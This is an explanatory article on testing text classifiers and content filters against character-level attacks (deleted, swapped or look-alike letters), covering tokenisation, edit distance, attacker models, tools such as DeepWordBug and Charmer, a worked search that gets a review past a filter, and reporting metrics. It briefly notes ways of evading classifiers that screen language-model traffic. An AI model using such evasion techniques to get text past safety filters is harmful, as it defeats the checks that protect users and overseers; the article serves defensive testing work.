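# Testing text classifiers against character-level attacks and certifying content filters

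## How a content filter reads text and why changed characters mislead it

A content filter consists of a text classifier, a threshold and any steps that prepare the text, and its output decides whether a system blocks, flags or allows a message. The easiest way to rewrite a message to get it through is to alter single characters by dropping a letter, doubling it or replacing it with a similar-looking symbol. Such a change is a character-level attack if it makes the classifier give the wrong label while people can still read the text. Researchers measure this weakness by automatically altering large numbers of test messages and counting how many the filter then gets wrong. Most of the difficulty in judging a filter is in knowing how well those counts predict what people achieve, since people can watch what the filter blocks and adapt their spelling.

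*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers, traces the problem to the evasion of spam filters in the early 2000s. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early trick in which spammers added innocent words to a message until the classifier took it for ordinary mail, though with enough added words the message may stop being spam at all. Social media platforms later faced the same problem, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks on classifiers for hate speech, rumours and misinformation as well as spam. The latest targets are the classifiers that screen what users send to a language model and what the model answers, so a disguised text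 may now be meant for a model as well as for people. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes prompts in ciphers and other encodings that the screening often fails to recognise but the language model can still interpret.

### From characters to a decision

Asthana and colleagues use the four-word film review "the acting is amateurish" as an example. Suppose a cinema's website holds back negative reviews until an employee has looked at them. The filter is a classifier trained on film reviews, and the label "negative" stands in for "harmful".

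The filter receives a row of 24 characters, including spaces. Unicode, the standard that gives every character of the world's scripts a number, assigns 97 to the Latin letter a and 1072 to the Cyrillic а, although the two look alike in most fonts. Software compares the numbers, so replacing an a in "amateurish" with the Cyrillic а produces a different string.

Next, the filter preprocesses the text. Many systems convert capitals to lowercase, cut the text at the spaces and split contractions such as "we'll". Some also normalise the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form. This also helps defend against changed characters. One such form, NFKC, turns full-width and decorative letters into plain ones, but it leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter.

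The tokeniser then splits the text into the units that the classifier's language model reads. It uses a fixed vocabulary, learned from a large body of text, that includes common words. Rarer words are split into smaller units. If the vocabulary contains "amateur" but not "amateurish", the tokeniser might split "amateurish" into "amateur" and "ish". Each entry in the vocabulary has a number that selects a vector, a list of values adjusted during training to capture how the unit is used in sentences.

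Comparing ordinary models doesn't show clearly how much these two steps matter, because the models differ in many other ways too. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained fourteen language models with the same architecture, training sources and starting values, but gave each a different tokeniser with its own preprocessing. On questions written in decorative Unicode characters, the models lost an average of 53% of their plain-text accuracy, while the one whose preprocessing included NFKC lost 11%.

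The classifier uses the vectors to compute a score for each label. In the example, it gave "negative" 63.7%. The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. The website holds the review back if the threshold is 50% but publishes it if the threshold is 70%.

Deleting the m gives "the acting is aateurish", which anyone can still read, but Asthana and colleagues report that the classifier labelled this version "positive" with a score of 91.2%. That leaves 8.8% for "negative", so the review goes online under either threshold. Replacing the u with an i ("amateirish") had much the same effect, with a score of 82.1% for "positive".

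### Why one letter can do so much

Changed characters first affect how the tokeniser splits the text. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, showed this on another film review with BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often retrain as a classifier. BERT's tokeniser split the clean text, "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature", into 13 tokens. They then replaced four of its 88 characters with neighbours on the keyboard, producing "8ts", "abd", "rathee" and "natuee", and the count rose to 17.

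BERT's tokeniser splits words by longest match. It finds the longest vocabulary entry at the start of the word, cuts it off, and repeats the search on the remainder. This does no harm to "communicates", since "communicate" and "s" together still carry the meaning. But "natuee" is split into "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" into "rat" and "hee". Kumar and colleagues point out that no combination of these pieces' vectors comes close to the vector for "nature" or "rather". Some of the pieces also add associations of their own. This may be why the score for "aateurish" swung to the other side instead of settling near the middle, though one example is not enough to establish that.

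Random typos can make a classifier much less accurate if there are enough of them. When Kumar and colleagues altered 5% of the characters in a large set of film reviews, the classifier's F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.93 to 0.79. At 15%, it was 0.51. The classifier's training texts contained the same kind of typos, so a lack of typos in training cannot explain the fall.

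Which word a typo falls in matters more than how many typos there are. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) ranked the words of each review by their influence on BERT's output and allowed one typo per text. A typo in the most influential word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in a random word cut it to 86.1% and one in the least influential word to 91.7%. Ten typos in uninfluential words lowered accuracy less than one in the most influential word. The classification of a short text often depends on one or two words, so an attacker only needs to misspell those. One of the misspelled words was "inspire", which became "inspird" and which BERT's tokenizer split into "ins", "pi" and "rd".

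Human readers show almost the opposite pattern. Sun and colleagues showed ten people 100 altered sentences for three seconds each. Participants noticed something wrong in 41 sentences on average when each sentence had five typos in its least influential words, but in only 19 when the typos were in the most influential words. "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd at once because everybody knows the word "it" by sight, yet the typo did not change the classifier's verdict. The test measured whether people notice a typo, not whether they understand the word. *HotFlip* (2017) reports a human study that supports the view that readers can usually infer the meaning after a few character changes. Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning. One of the attacks that Asthana and colleagues ran turned "amateurish" into "enthusiastic", which made the classifier's new label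 correct.

Newer models than BERT still split text into pieces. The tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both treat "doctor" as a single token. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Their fourteen models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy to typos, scanning errors and similar noise in English. They lost an average of 11% to look-alike substitution, which replaces a character with one that looks the same or similar, with losses ranging from 3% to 28% depending on the tokeniser. These losses are modest, but the models were answering simple quiz questions, not filtering content, and the changes imitated everyday errors, so nobody had searched for the most harmful ones. Larger models did only slightly better. Models with the same tokeniser and 300 million, one billion and seven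 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% over all the kinds of change together.

Fragmentation is only part of the explanation. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models failed, even though each word has its own token. They also cite 2025 work by Geh and colleagues, which got text past LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, two classifiers that screen the traffic of language models, by changing how the text was divided into tokens without altering the characters.

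One remedy is a model that reads single characters or bytes instead of words, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiment of Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level model was among the most robust to spelling errors, because it reads "doctro" as the same six bytes as "doctor" in a slightly different order. *HotFlip* argues that character-level models are more brittle, because they compute a vector for any string and a small change to the string can produce a misleading vector. Gao and colleagues attacked both word-level and character-level models with a program that first searches for the important words. The best variant of their attack removed on average 68% of the word-level model's accuracy and 48% of the character-level model's. These results are compatible if reading characters protects better against accidental errors than against changes chosen by an attacker.

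### Counting the edits

Four operations make up nearly all character-level attacks. Gao and colleagues illustrate them on harmless words, among them "Artist":

| Operation | Result | Levenshtein distance from "Artist" |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion of a letter | Articst | 1 |
| Deletion of a letter | Artst | 1 |
| Substitution of a letter | Arxist | 1 |
| Swap of two neighbouring letters | Artsit | 2 |

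The last column gives the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the measure in 1965. Replacing a character with a look-alike counts as one edit. The misspelt review about human nature is four edits from the original, one for each mistyped word.

To compute the distance, write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. If either number is zero, the distance equals the other number, because every character has to go in or come out. Otherwise D(i, j) is the smallest of these values:

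- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for a deletion;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for an insertion;
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters at the end are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other.

A program fills in the values from the shortest beginnings upwards and reads off the last one.

Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits in Levenshtein distance, which allows only insertions, deletions and substitutions. Gao and colleagues, for example, change "heart" to "herat" in "this film has a special place in my heart". One can delete the a and insert it again after the r, or substitute both letters. A single edit isn't enough, because an insertion or deletion would change the word's length and a substitution would correct only one of the two positions that differ. A variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit. Anyone who compares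 two tests, or reads a guarantee for "one edit", needs to know which of the two distances applies.

Edit distance also ignores what a change looks like and how long the text is. Replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а that looks the same counts as one edit, and so does putting an x in the middle of a word. Five edits could alter every word of a four-word review but only a small part of a long email. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 edits per text in their main experiments. Half the news items in one of their collections had 40 words or fewer, and each edit could spoil a different word for the word-reading model, so the limit allowed damage to three quarters of the words in a typical item.

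### Detection rate, false positive rate and threshold

A filter's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful texts it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its filter flags 90 of the harmful messages and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The detection rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%, but more than half of the 189 flagged messages are harmless because harmless messages are so much more common.

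A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. A character-level attack lowers the detection rate and leaves the false positive rate unchanged, because only the writers of harmful messages change their spelling. Attackers could also try to get harmless text flagged, for instance to have somebody else banned, but Asthana and colleagues expected this to be much less common and attacked only toxic comments in their abuse data. The operator can respond by lowering the threshold, but only up to a point. To hold back the review with the missing m, the cinema would have to lower its threshold to 8.8%, which would probably stop many favourable reviews too.

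A threshold set on one dataset can also raise more false alarms on another. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tuned a check for manipulated inputs to raise false alarms on 5% of clean texts, but the rate rose to between 8% and 18% on an unfamiliar set of labels and in other languages.

### Two meanings of certification

Computer scientists and public authorities mean different things by certifying a filter. In computer science, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of up to a stated number of edits, called the certified radius, can alter the label a particular classifier gives a particular text. *CERT-ED* (2024) presents a method that provides such guarantees for edit distance, counted in characters or whole words depending on how the text is split. If the review "the acting is amateurish" had a certified radius of one character in Levenshtein distance, deleting the m could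 not change its label, but swapping two neighbouring letters might, because a swap counts as two edits. The proof does not show that the label is correct, since a classifier can mislabel a text and keep the same wrong label under every small change.

Official certification, more clearly called accreditation, is an authority's decision that a filter product meets a published standard, based on documents, tests or both. The decision can cover the threshold, the preprocessing and how the operator runs the system, which a proof about the classifier alone need not cover. Accreditation neither requires such a proof nor follows from one, even if the classifier has a proof for every text in its test set.

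## Choosing the attacker to simulate and the tool to simulate it

A test of a filter simulates an attacker, and its result holds only for attackers with similar abilities. Someone who has downloaded the classifier can do things that a person typing into a comment box cannot, but the person typing may try attacks that no tool simulates. A tester should therefore write a description of the attacker, which security engineers call a threat model, before choosing a tool.

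Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender and ask researchers to state its rules. They mainly criticise research on image classifiers, where well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real product whose attackers had to make changes that nobody would notice. The rules they propose instead, which all apply to text, cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and freedom of action, and the order in which the two sides move.

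### The choices to write down

An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers set in training, can calculate how changes to the input would affect the output. This is realistic when an operator uses a published classifier, which anyone can download. Other attackers can only submit texts and see the result. Some filters return a score for each label, while others just publish or block the message, and this makes a great difference to a search program. If an edit lowers the score for "negative" from 88% to 61%, the edit helped, even though the filter still blocks the text. If the attacker sees only "blocked" before and after the edit, the program can't tell whether the edit helped.

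Researchers use the usual names for these levels of access inconsistently. Gilmer and colleagues call an attack "blackbox" if the attacker doesn't know the system's details but may ask it to label texts. Alsmadi and colleagues put DeepWordBug in this class, while Asthana and colleagues call it a "gray box" attack, which assumes some information about the classifier. A test report is clearer if it states whether the attacker sees the weights, the scores or only the decision.

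Testers also need to choose how many queries the attacker can make. Asthana and colleagues allowed each attack 500 queries per text. A person posting on a social network may get far fewer, since the network might ban them the first time they upload forbidden material, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. But an attacker with several accounts can make more queries, and one who practises on a similar classifier at home has no limit, though what works there may fail on the real filter.

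The tester must next choose which edits the attacker may make, how many, and in which words. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between changes that nobody can see and changes that only preserve the content. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Readers of a misspelt message may be just as tolerant, so a tester who allows only invisible look-alikes leaves out much of what attackers can do. Most tools also work by altering a given message, so they simulate only an attacker who has to get one particular text through. A spammer who wants to advertise a product can write a new message from scratch.

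The attack's goal determines which results count as successes. Many tools count any change of label, including when the filter starts flagging a harmless text. For a filter, getting harmful text through is usually the more important goal. If s(x) is the filter's "harmful" score for text x, and t is the threshold, an attack with this goal succeeds when s(x) ≥ t for the original and s(x′) < t for the altered text x′. If the filter has several harmful labels, an edit can change a harmful comment's label, for example from "insult" to "threat", without getting it past the filter. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a goal for classifiers that can give a text several labels at once. The score for "benign" must rise above 50% and the score for every harmful label must fall below 50%.

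The tester also has to decide whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether they keep responding to each other. If the attacker commits to a method before the defender trains the classifier, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. An adaptive attacker moves after the defender and changes method when the filter improves. Running a tool once against a finished filter simulates an attacker who moves last but uses only the method programmed into the tool.

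### What is known about real attackers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, while research has mostly studied other tactics. A gradient shows how strongly each part of the input pushes the classifier's output up or down, and calculating it requires the classifier's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues found no attack that had used gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They then obtained data from a security company whose classifier detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the classifier was uncertain about some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

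This evidence has gaps. A victim may not be able to tell how an attacker found a working change, and the 9,000 samples included only pages to which the classifier gave uncertain scores, so pages that fooled it completely were missing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection software, but it relies partly on Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no survey of attackers.

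Another of their cases is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send query after query. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily connect it with a particular edit. A tool that sends hundreds of versions of a text to the classifier alone simulates an attacker who has already got past the other layers and can see the score.

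The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much effort or money an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

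A realistic attacker on a typical content filter sees only its decisions, can make a modest number of queries and knows the readers well. The standard tools simulate an attacker who sees scores, can query without limit and knows nothing about the readers, so their results are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what people can do.

### The parts of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source Python library, includes most of the attacks in this section. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) noticed that published attacks shared many components, and in *TextAttack* they split each attack into four parts: a transformation, a set of constraints, a goal function and a search method.

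The transformation generates altered versions of a text, for example every version with one letter missing. The constraints remove versions that break a rule. A rule may set a maximum edit distance, exclude short words or require that the sentence keep its meaning according to another language model. The goal function uses the classifier's output to determine whether the attack has succeeded and to score how close each version came. The search method selects which versions to submit to the classifier and which to alter further.

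Morris and colleagues call a fixed combination of these parts a recipe, and their library contained recipes for 16 published attacks. A tester can change one part and keep the rest, for instance by replacing the goal function to apply the goal of Bespalov and colleagues while keeping the same search.

The library can attack anything that accepts a list of texts and returns a list of scores, so the tester can connect the complete filter, including normalisation, instead of the classifier alone. If the filter returns only decisions, the tester can convert them to scores of 0% and 100%. The program will run, but most of the searches described below compare small changes in the score, which these two values cannot show.

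### HotFlip and DeepWordBug

HotFlip, from 2017, needs the weights. It attacks classifiers that read single characters, and it represents each character as a row of zeros with a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Let g(i, c) be the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the entry for character c at position i. Replacing character a with character b at that position then changes the error by approximately

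g(i, b) − g(i, a).

The larger this value, the more the replacement should mislead the classifier. One gradient calculation gives the estimate for every replacement at every position. For a text of 25 characters and an alphabet of 27 symbols (the letters and the space), it covers 650 replacements without running the classifier on any of the altered texts. The method also covers insertions and deletions, since these amount to shifting the characters that follow. The estimates are approximate, so a program still has to run the classifier on the best candidates.

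HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits, up to a set limit. It keeps a fixed number of the most promising versions, tries further edits on each, and again keeps the best. In the HotFlip experiments, this worked better than greedy search, which keeps only one version at each step. The method doesn't transfer directly to a classifier with a tokeniser, because the gradients are only for tokens, and changing one letter can replace several tokens at once.

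DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack by Gao and colleagues, needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. It first ranks the words by how much the classifier's output depends on them, then misspells them in that order until the label changes. The only limit on how different the text may become is a maximum edit distance. In their comparison, Morris and colleagues give the original success rate on a collection of news items as 72.5% against an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. Their own version had a success rate of 83.4% against their own LSTM on the same collection.

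### A greedy search by hand

Suppose the cinema's filter receives the review "dull plot and tired jokes", gives "negative" a score of 88%, and holds back everything at or above a threshold of 50%. All scores in this example are invented. The search follows TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug. The score for the original costs one query. The program then replaces each word in turn with a placeholder that the classifier doesn't know and submits the result:

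| Word replaced | Score for "negative" | Fall from 88% |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 61% | 27 points |
| tired | 70% | 18 points |
| jokes | 83% | 5 points |
| plot | 86% | 2 points |
| and | 88% | 0 points |

After six queries the program knows the order in which to attack the words. It makes one misspelling of "dull" with each of the four operations and submits all four. It keeps the one with the lowest score, "dlul", which brings the review down to 58%. That is still above the threshold, so the program leaves "dlul" in place and turns to "tired":

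| Word | Insertion | Deletion | Swap | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | duoll, 66% | dul, 72% | dlul, 58% | dvll, 63% |
| tired | tirned, 45% | tird, 52% | tierd, 49% | tjred, 41% |

Three of the misspellings of "tired" get the review past the classifier, and the program picks the one with the lowest score. It reaches the result, "dlul plot and tjred jokes", after 1 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 14 queries. The result's Levenshtein distance from the original is three, because the swap counts as two edits.

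The attack would have failed with a budget of ten queries, and the test would have recorded the review as robustly classified. Those ten queries would have been enough for the attack to succeed if the threshold had been 70%, because "dlul" alone lowers the score to 58%.

The search is called greedy because it always takes the best next step and never goes back. It tried "tjred" only in a review that already contained "dlul". If "dull plot and tjred jokes" would have scored 48%, one edit would have been enough, and the search missed it. This can happen even though hiding "tired" completely left the score at 70%, because the fragments of a misspelt word can shift the score more than removing the word does. The number of edits a greedy attack needs is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number that works, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no working edit exists.

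Testing every possible edit would give certainty but is rarely practical. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, this short review has 1,351 different versions one edit away and several hundred thousand two edits away. The greedy search needs far fewer queries. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of TextAttack's documentation, describes a run in which DeepWordBug attacked 157 film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. It changed the label of 128 of them, with an average of 32.7 queries. We would expect about 32, because the reviews had 19 words on average and the program changed about three words in each. That takes one query for the original, 19 for the ranking and 12 for the misspellings.

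Programs can also rank the words by deleting each one, by using gradients, or by multiplying the effect of the placeholder by the largest effect that any edit of the word achieves. Bespalov and colleagues compared these methods with the placeholder alone, which they recommend for most purposes. Their greedy searches performed well compared with beam search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of altered texts.

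### TextBugger, Pruthi's attack and Charmer

TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues published in 2019, has one version that uses the classifier's weights and another that uses only its scores. Both first look for the most important words, as DeepWordBug does. For each word, the program tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two neighbouring characters, substituting a similar-looking character, and replacing the whole word with one of related meaning. It keeps the most damaging change. As the main constraint, a language model turns the original and altered sentences into vectors, and the program rejects versions whose vectors are too far apart. Li and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on film reviews against the version of Amazon's text analysis service then in use.

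In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) simulate human typing errors, mainly to test a defence that predicts the intended words before classification. Their attack swaps, deletes or inserts letters, or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It doesn't change the first or last letter of a word, and it skips words of fewer than four letters. It needs the classifier's scores and tries the possible edits across the text before keeping the best. The word "amateurish" alone has nine places to insert a letter between the first and the last, so a 26-letter alphabet allows 234 insertions. One edit per review lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%.

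*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, which extends the thorough search and is designed to save queries. Charmer uses the classifier's scores, limits the Levenshtein distance for the whole text and does not rank words. It places a test character at every position, including the gaps between characters, and measures how much the classifier's error changes. It then tries the whole alphabet only at the most sensitive positions, keeps the best single edit and starts again.

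"Dull plot and tired jokes" has 51 positions to test (25 characters and 26 gaps). If the program keeps 20 of them and the alphabet has 27 symbols, one round takes about 590 queries. That is less than half the number needed to try all 1,351 versions, but more than the 500 queries that Asthana and colleagues allowed for an entire attack. Against BERT on film reviews, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported a success rate 4.84 percentage points above that of the best earlier attack, and they also attacked the much larger model Llama 2. Charmer suits a tester who owns the filter and wants to know how few edits can defeat it. Because it limits the Levenshtein distance directly, its results are also easier to compare with a certified radius than those of an attack that limits the number of words.

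### Searched edits and random typos

A program that makes random typos needs no access to the filter. It simulates people who type carelessly, and perhaps also an attacker who misspells words without any feedback. Experiments with BERT on film reviews show how much more damage an attacker can do by searching for effective typos. Sun and colleagues found that a single typo lowered accuracy by about 7 points in a random word and by 24 points in the most influential word, though they didn't test every possible typo in every word. Pruthi and colleagues searched over the possible edits, and one edit per review lowered accuracy by more than 44 points. The classifiers and test reviews in the two studies weren't identical, so the 24-point and 44-point losses are only roughly comparable, but the differences between the three losses are too large to be explained by that alone.

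A test with random typos can therefore make a weak filter look robust, but it still belongs in a test plan. If a filter loses 20 points to random typos, the operator has a problem with ordinary users' text even without an attacker. If the random edits and the edits found by search are equal in number and kind, the difference between the two results shows how much an attacker gains from access to the scores.

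Random edits also become more dangerous when the attacker can repeat them. If each random version of a text has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real attempts are not quite independent, because most typos won't hide a text that the filter recognises by several words. Gilmer and colleagues saw the effect of repetition with pictures of handwritten digits. Without using any knowledge of the classifier, which had the best defence of the time, they drew a line at a random place across each picture and submitted the result. The median number of queries until the classifier made a mistake was six. An attacker who sees only the filter's decisions can do the same with text. A tester can simulate this by making random versions of each harmful text, up to the query budget, and recording whether any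 of them passes.

Gilmer and colleagues also suggest training the filter on a few kinds of random change and testing it on others, which gives some idea of how it handles changes that nobody foresaw. They warn that this won't settle how well the filter would withstand an intelligent attacker, since random changes generally affect classifiers less than changes an attacker chooses.

### What the default settings measure

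Two tests that use an attack of the same name can measure different things, because a recipe contains many settings and a library's version can differ from the original. Morris and colleagues attacked one LSTM, trained on film reviews, with several of their recipes in the default settings. The LSTM classified 77.3% of the reviews correctly without an attack.

| Recipe in TextAttack | What it changes | Limit | Accuracy under attack |
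|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | Levenshtein distance of 30 | 23.5% |
| Pruthi | characters | one word, at least four letters long | 59.0% |
| HotFlip | whole words | two words, with similar meaning and the same part of speech | 64.6% |

HotFlip is the only one of the three that uses the weights, yet it did the least damage. Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a classifier seems more robust against a strictly stronger attacker, since that attacker could always copy the weaker one. The likely cause is an incomplete search. Here, however, the cause is that TextAttack's HotFlip may only replace at most two words with near-synonyms, so its result doesn't measure robustness to misspellings. Someone who chose HotFlip by name to test character-level attacks would get a reassuring figure for a different threat.

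A limit of 30 edits hardly restricts DeepWordBug here, as with the short news items of Gao and colleagues. The recipe changes each word at most once and doesn't touch very common words such as "the". A 19-word review with eight common words can therefore reach a distance of at most 22, with a swap, which counts as two edits, in each of the other eleven words. To compare short and long texts, a tester should set the limit in proportion to the length, or report results for one, two, three and more edits separately.

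The recipe also picks the position of each edit within a word at random. In the worked example, it tried "dul" but not "ull". Two runs can therefore give different results, and a repeated or more thorough search would use more queries but probably find more successful attacks.

TextBugger's default settings combine character edits with replacing words by related ones, so a tester who wants to measure character edits alone has to remove the word replacement. Even then, the results can depend on which version of the program is used. Asthana and colleagues ran TextBugger from both TextAttack and a similar library called OpenAttack. On long film reviews, the OpenAttack version succeeded in 79% of attempts and the TextAttack version in 57%, while on short ones the figures were 65% and 68%. The long-review figures come from about 42,000 attempts with one library and 14,000 with the other, so the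 texts were not all the same, and the difference between the programs may account for only part of the gap.

For the cinema, whose visitors see only whether their review appears, a reasonable plan would start with DeepWordBug and change most of its defaults. The tester would attack the whole filter at its real threshold, using only the negative reviews that it catches. A limit of three edits and 50 queries per review would bring the search closer to what a patient visitor might do, though DeepWordBug would still use the filter's scores. To cover visitors who have no scores, the tester would also try up to 50 random versions of each review, again with at most three edits, and use only the filter's decisions. The tester would report the settings, library version and random seed, because another tester can't reproduce the results without them.

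## Calculating and reporting the loss of accuracy

For each text, an attack tool records the filter's decision before and after the attack, the edits, and the number of queries. Testers can calculate a percentage from these records in several ways, and the same filter may look fairly robust by one and nearly useless by another. For a content filter, the most important figure is usually the share of harmful texts it still catches. This share may fall sharply while accuracy barely changes.

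### The formulas

Suppose a test set has H harmful and B harmless texts, and the filter classifies h of the harmful and b of the harmless ones correctly. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered texts, is (h + b) / (H + B). The tool then attacks some or all of the correctly classified texts. Call the number it attacks a, and let u and v be the numbers of harmful and harmless texts whose label it changes. It skips the texts that the filter already gets wrong. The results are:

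- accuracy under attack = (h + b − u − v) / (H + B);
- attack success rate = (u + v) / a;
- detection rate under attack = (h − u) / H;
- false positive rate under attack = (B − b + v) / B.

A report can also give the share of characters the attack changed, which is the Levenshtein distance between the original and altered texts divided by the number of characters in the original. For "dlul plot and tjred jokes", the result of the greedy search described earlier, this is 3/25, or 12%. Many studies, including *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), give the share of words changed instead, which here is two of five, or 40%. The report should state whether the share is of characters or words. Testers usually average either share over successful attacks only.

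The mean number of queries is the total number of queries divided by a, the number of attacks. Failed attacks often take more queries than successful ones, because the program goes through all the words before it stops. If 270 successful attacks take 30 queries each and 180 failed ones take 70 each, the mean is 46, which describes neither group. It is better to give a separate mean for each group.

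### A worked example

For example, a test set might contain 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts. The filter correctly classifies 450 of the harmful texts and 475 of the harmless ones, so its clean accuracy is 92.5%. A tool attacks the 450 harmful texts and gets 270 of them past the filter. In a second version of the test, it also attacks the 475 harmless texts and makes the filter flag 190 of them.

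| Measure | Before the attack | Only harmful texts attacked | All texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 65.5% | 46.5% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 36% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 43% |
| Attack success rate | – | 60% | 49.7% |

When the tool attacks only harmful texts, the share of them that the filter catches falls from nine in ten to about one in three. Accuracy falls by only 27 points, because half the test set is unaltered harmless text. When the tool attacks the harmless texts too, accuracy drops below half, although no more harmful text gets through than before. The attack success rate goes down, since the harmless texts were harder to flip. The second attack would therefore seem much worse for the operator when judged by accuracy, but milder when judged by attack success rate.

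Accuracy also depends on the share of texts that are harmful. If only 1% were harmful, as on the platform in the earlier example, the attack on harmful texts would lower accuracy from 94.95% to 94.41%. The detection rate would still fall from 90% to 36%.

The attack success rate has a different weakness. It leaves out the harmful texts that the filter missed before the attack. Suppose a second filter catches only the 300 most obvious of the 500 harmful texts, and the tool gets 135 of those through. Under attack, this filter catches 165 of the 500 texts, or 33%, which is less than the first filter's 36%, even though its lower attack success rate (45%, against 60%) makes it seem more robust. The detection rate under attack includes both kinds of miss. If the tool attacks every harmful text that the filter catches, this rate equals the clean detection rate multiplied by one minus the attack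 success rate on harmful texts, which for the first filter is 90% × 40% = 36%.

A "60% drop" may also be ambiguous. The detection rate in the example fell by 54 percentage points, which is 60% of its starting value. Giving the rates before and after avoids the problem.

### Different definitions under the same name

Published figures for the attack success rate don't all follow the formula above. In the DeepWordBug run from TextAttack's documentation, the attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. The classifier had mislabelled the other 43 of the 200 reviews before the attack, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%.

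*TextDecepter* (2020) defines the attack success rate as the difference between the accuracy before and after the attack. In the same run, that would be 78.5% − 14.5%, or 64%. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of wrong labels after the attack by the number of texts in the dataset. If the dataset includes the 43 reviews that the classifier mislabeled before the attack, and they stay wrong, the result is 171/200, or 85.5%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) subtracts the attack success rate from 100% and calls the result adversarial accuracy. That would be 100% − 81.5%, or 18.5%, which is four points above the accuracy under attack. OpenAttack, the other common library, divides by the number of texts attacked, so a reader has to know which texts the tester included.

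The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts. A test that counts a text as lost when any of 50 random versions gets through will give a much higher rate than one that makes a single version of each text. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published comparisons of attacks on language models. They also report that definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous and that published code often leaves out the calculation.

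*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that testers who run several tools combine the results text by text. Suppose a classifier detects 450 of 500 harmful texts before any attack. The greedy search gets 270 of those 450 through, and random typos get 90 through, including 30 on which the greedy search failed. An attacker who can use both methods succeeds with 300 texts, so the detection rate under attack is 150 out of 500, or 30%. Reporting only the more successful tool would give 36%.

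### What else changes the result

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the test procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sample can change the measured rate even when the model stays the same. In tests of content filters, changing the threshold can also change the measured rate.

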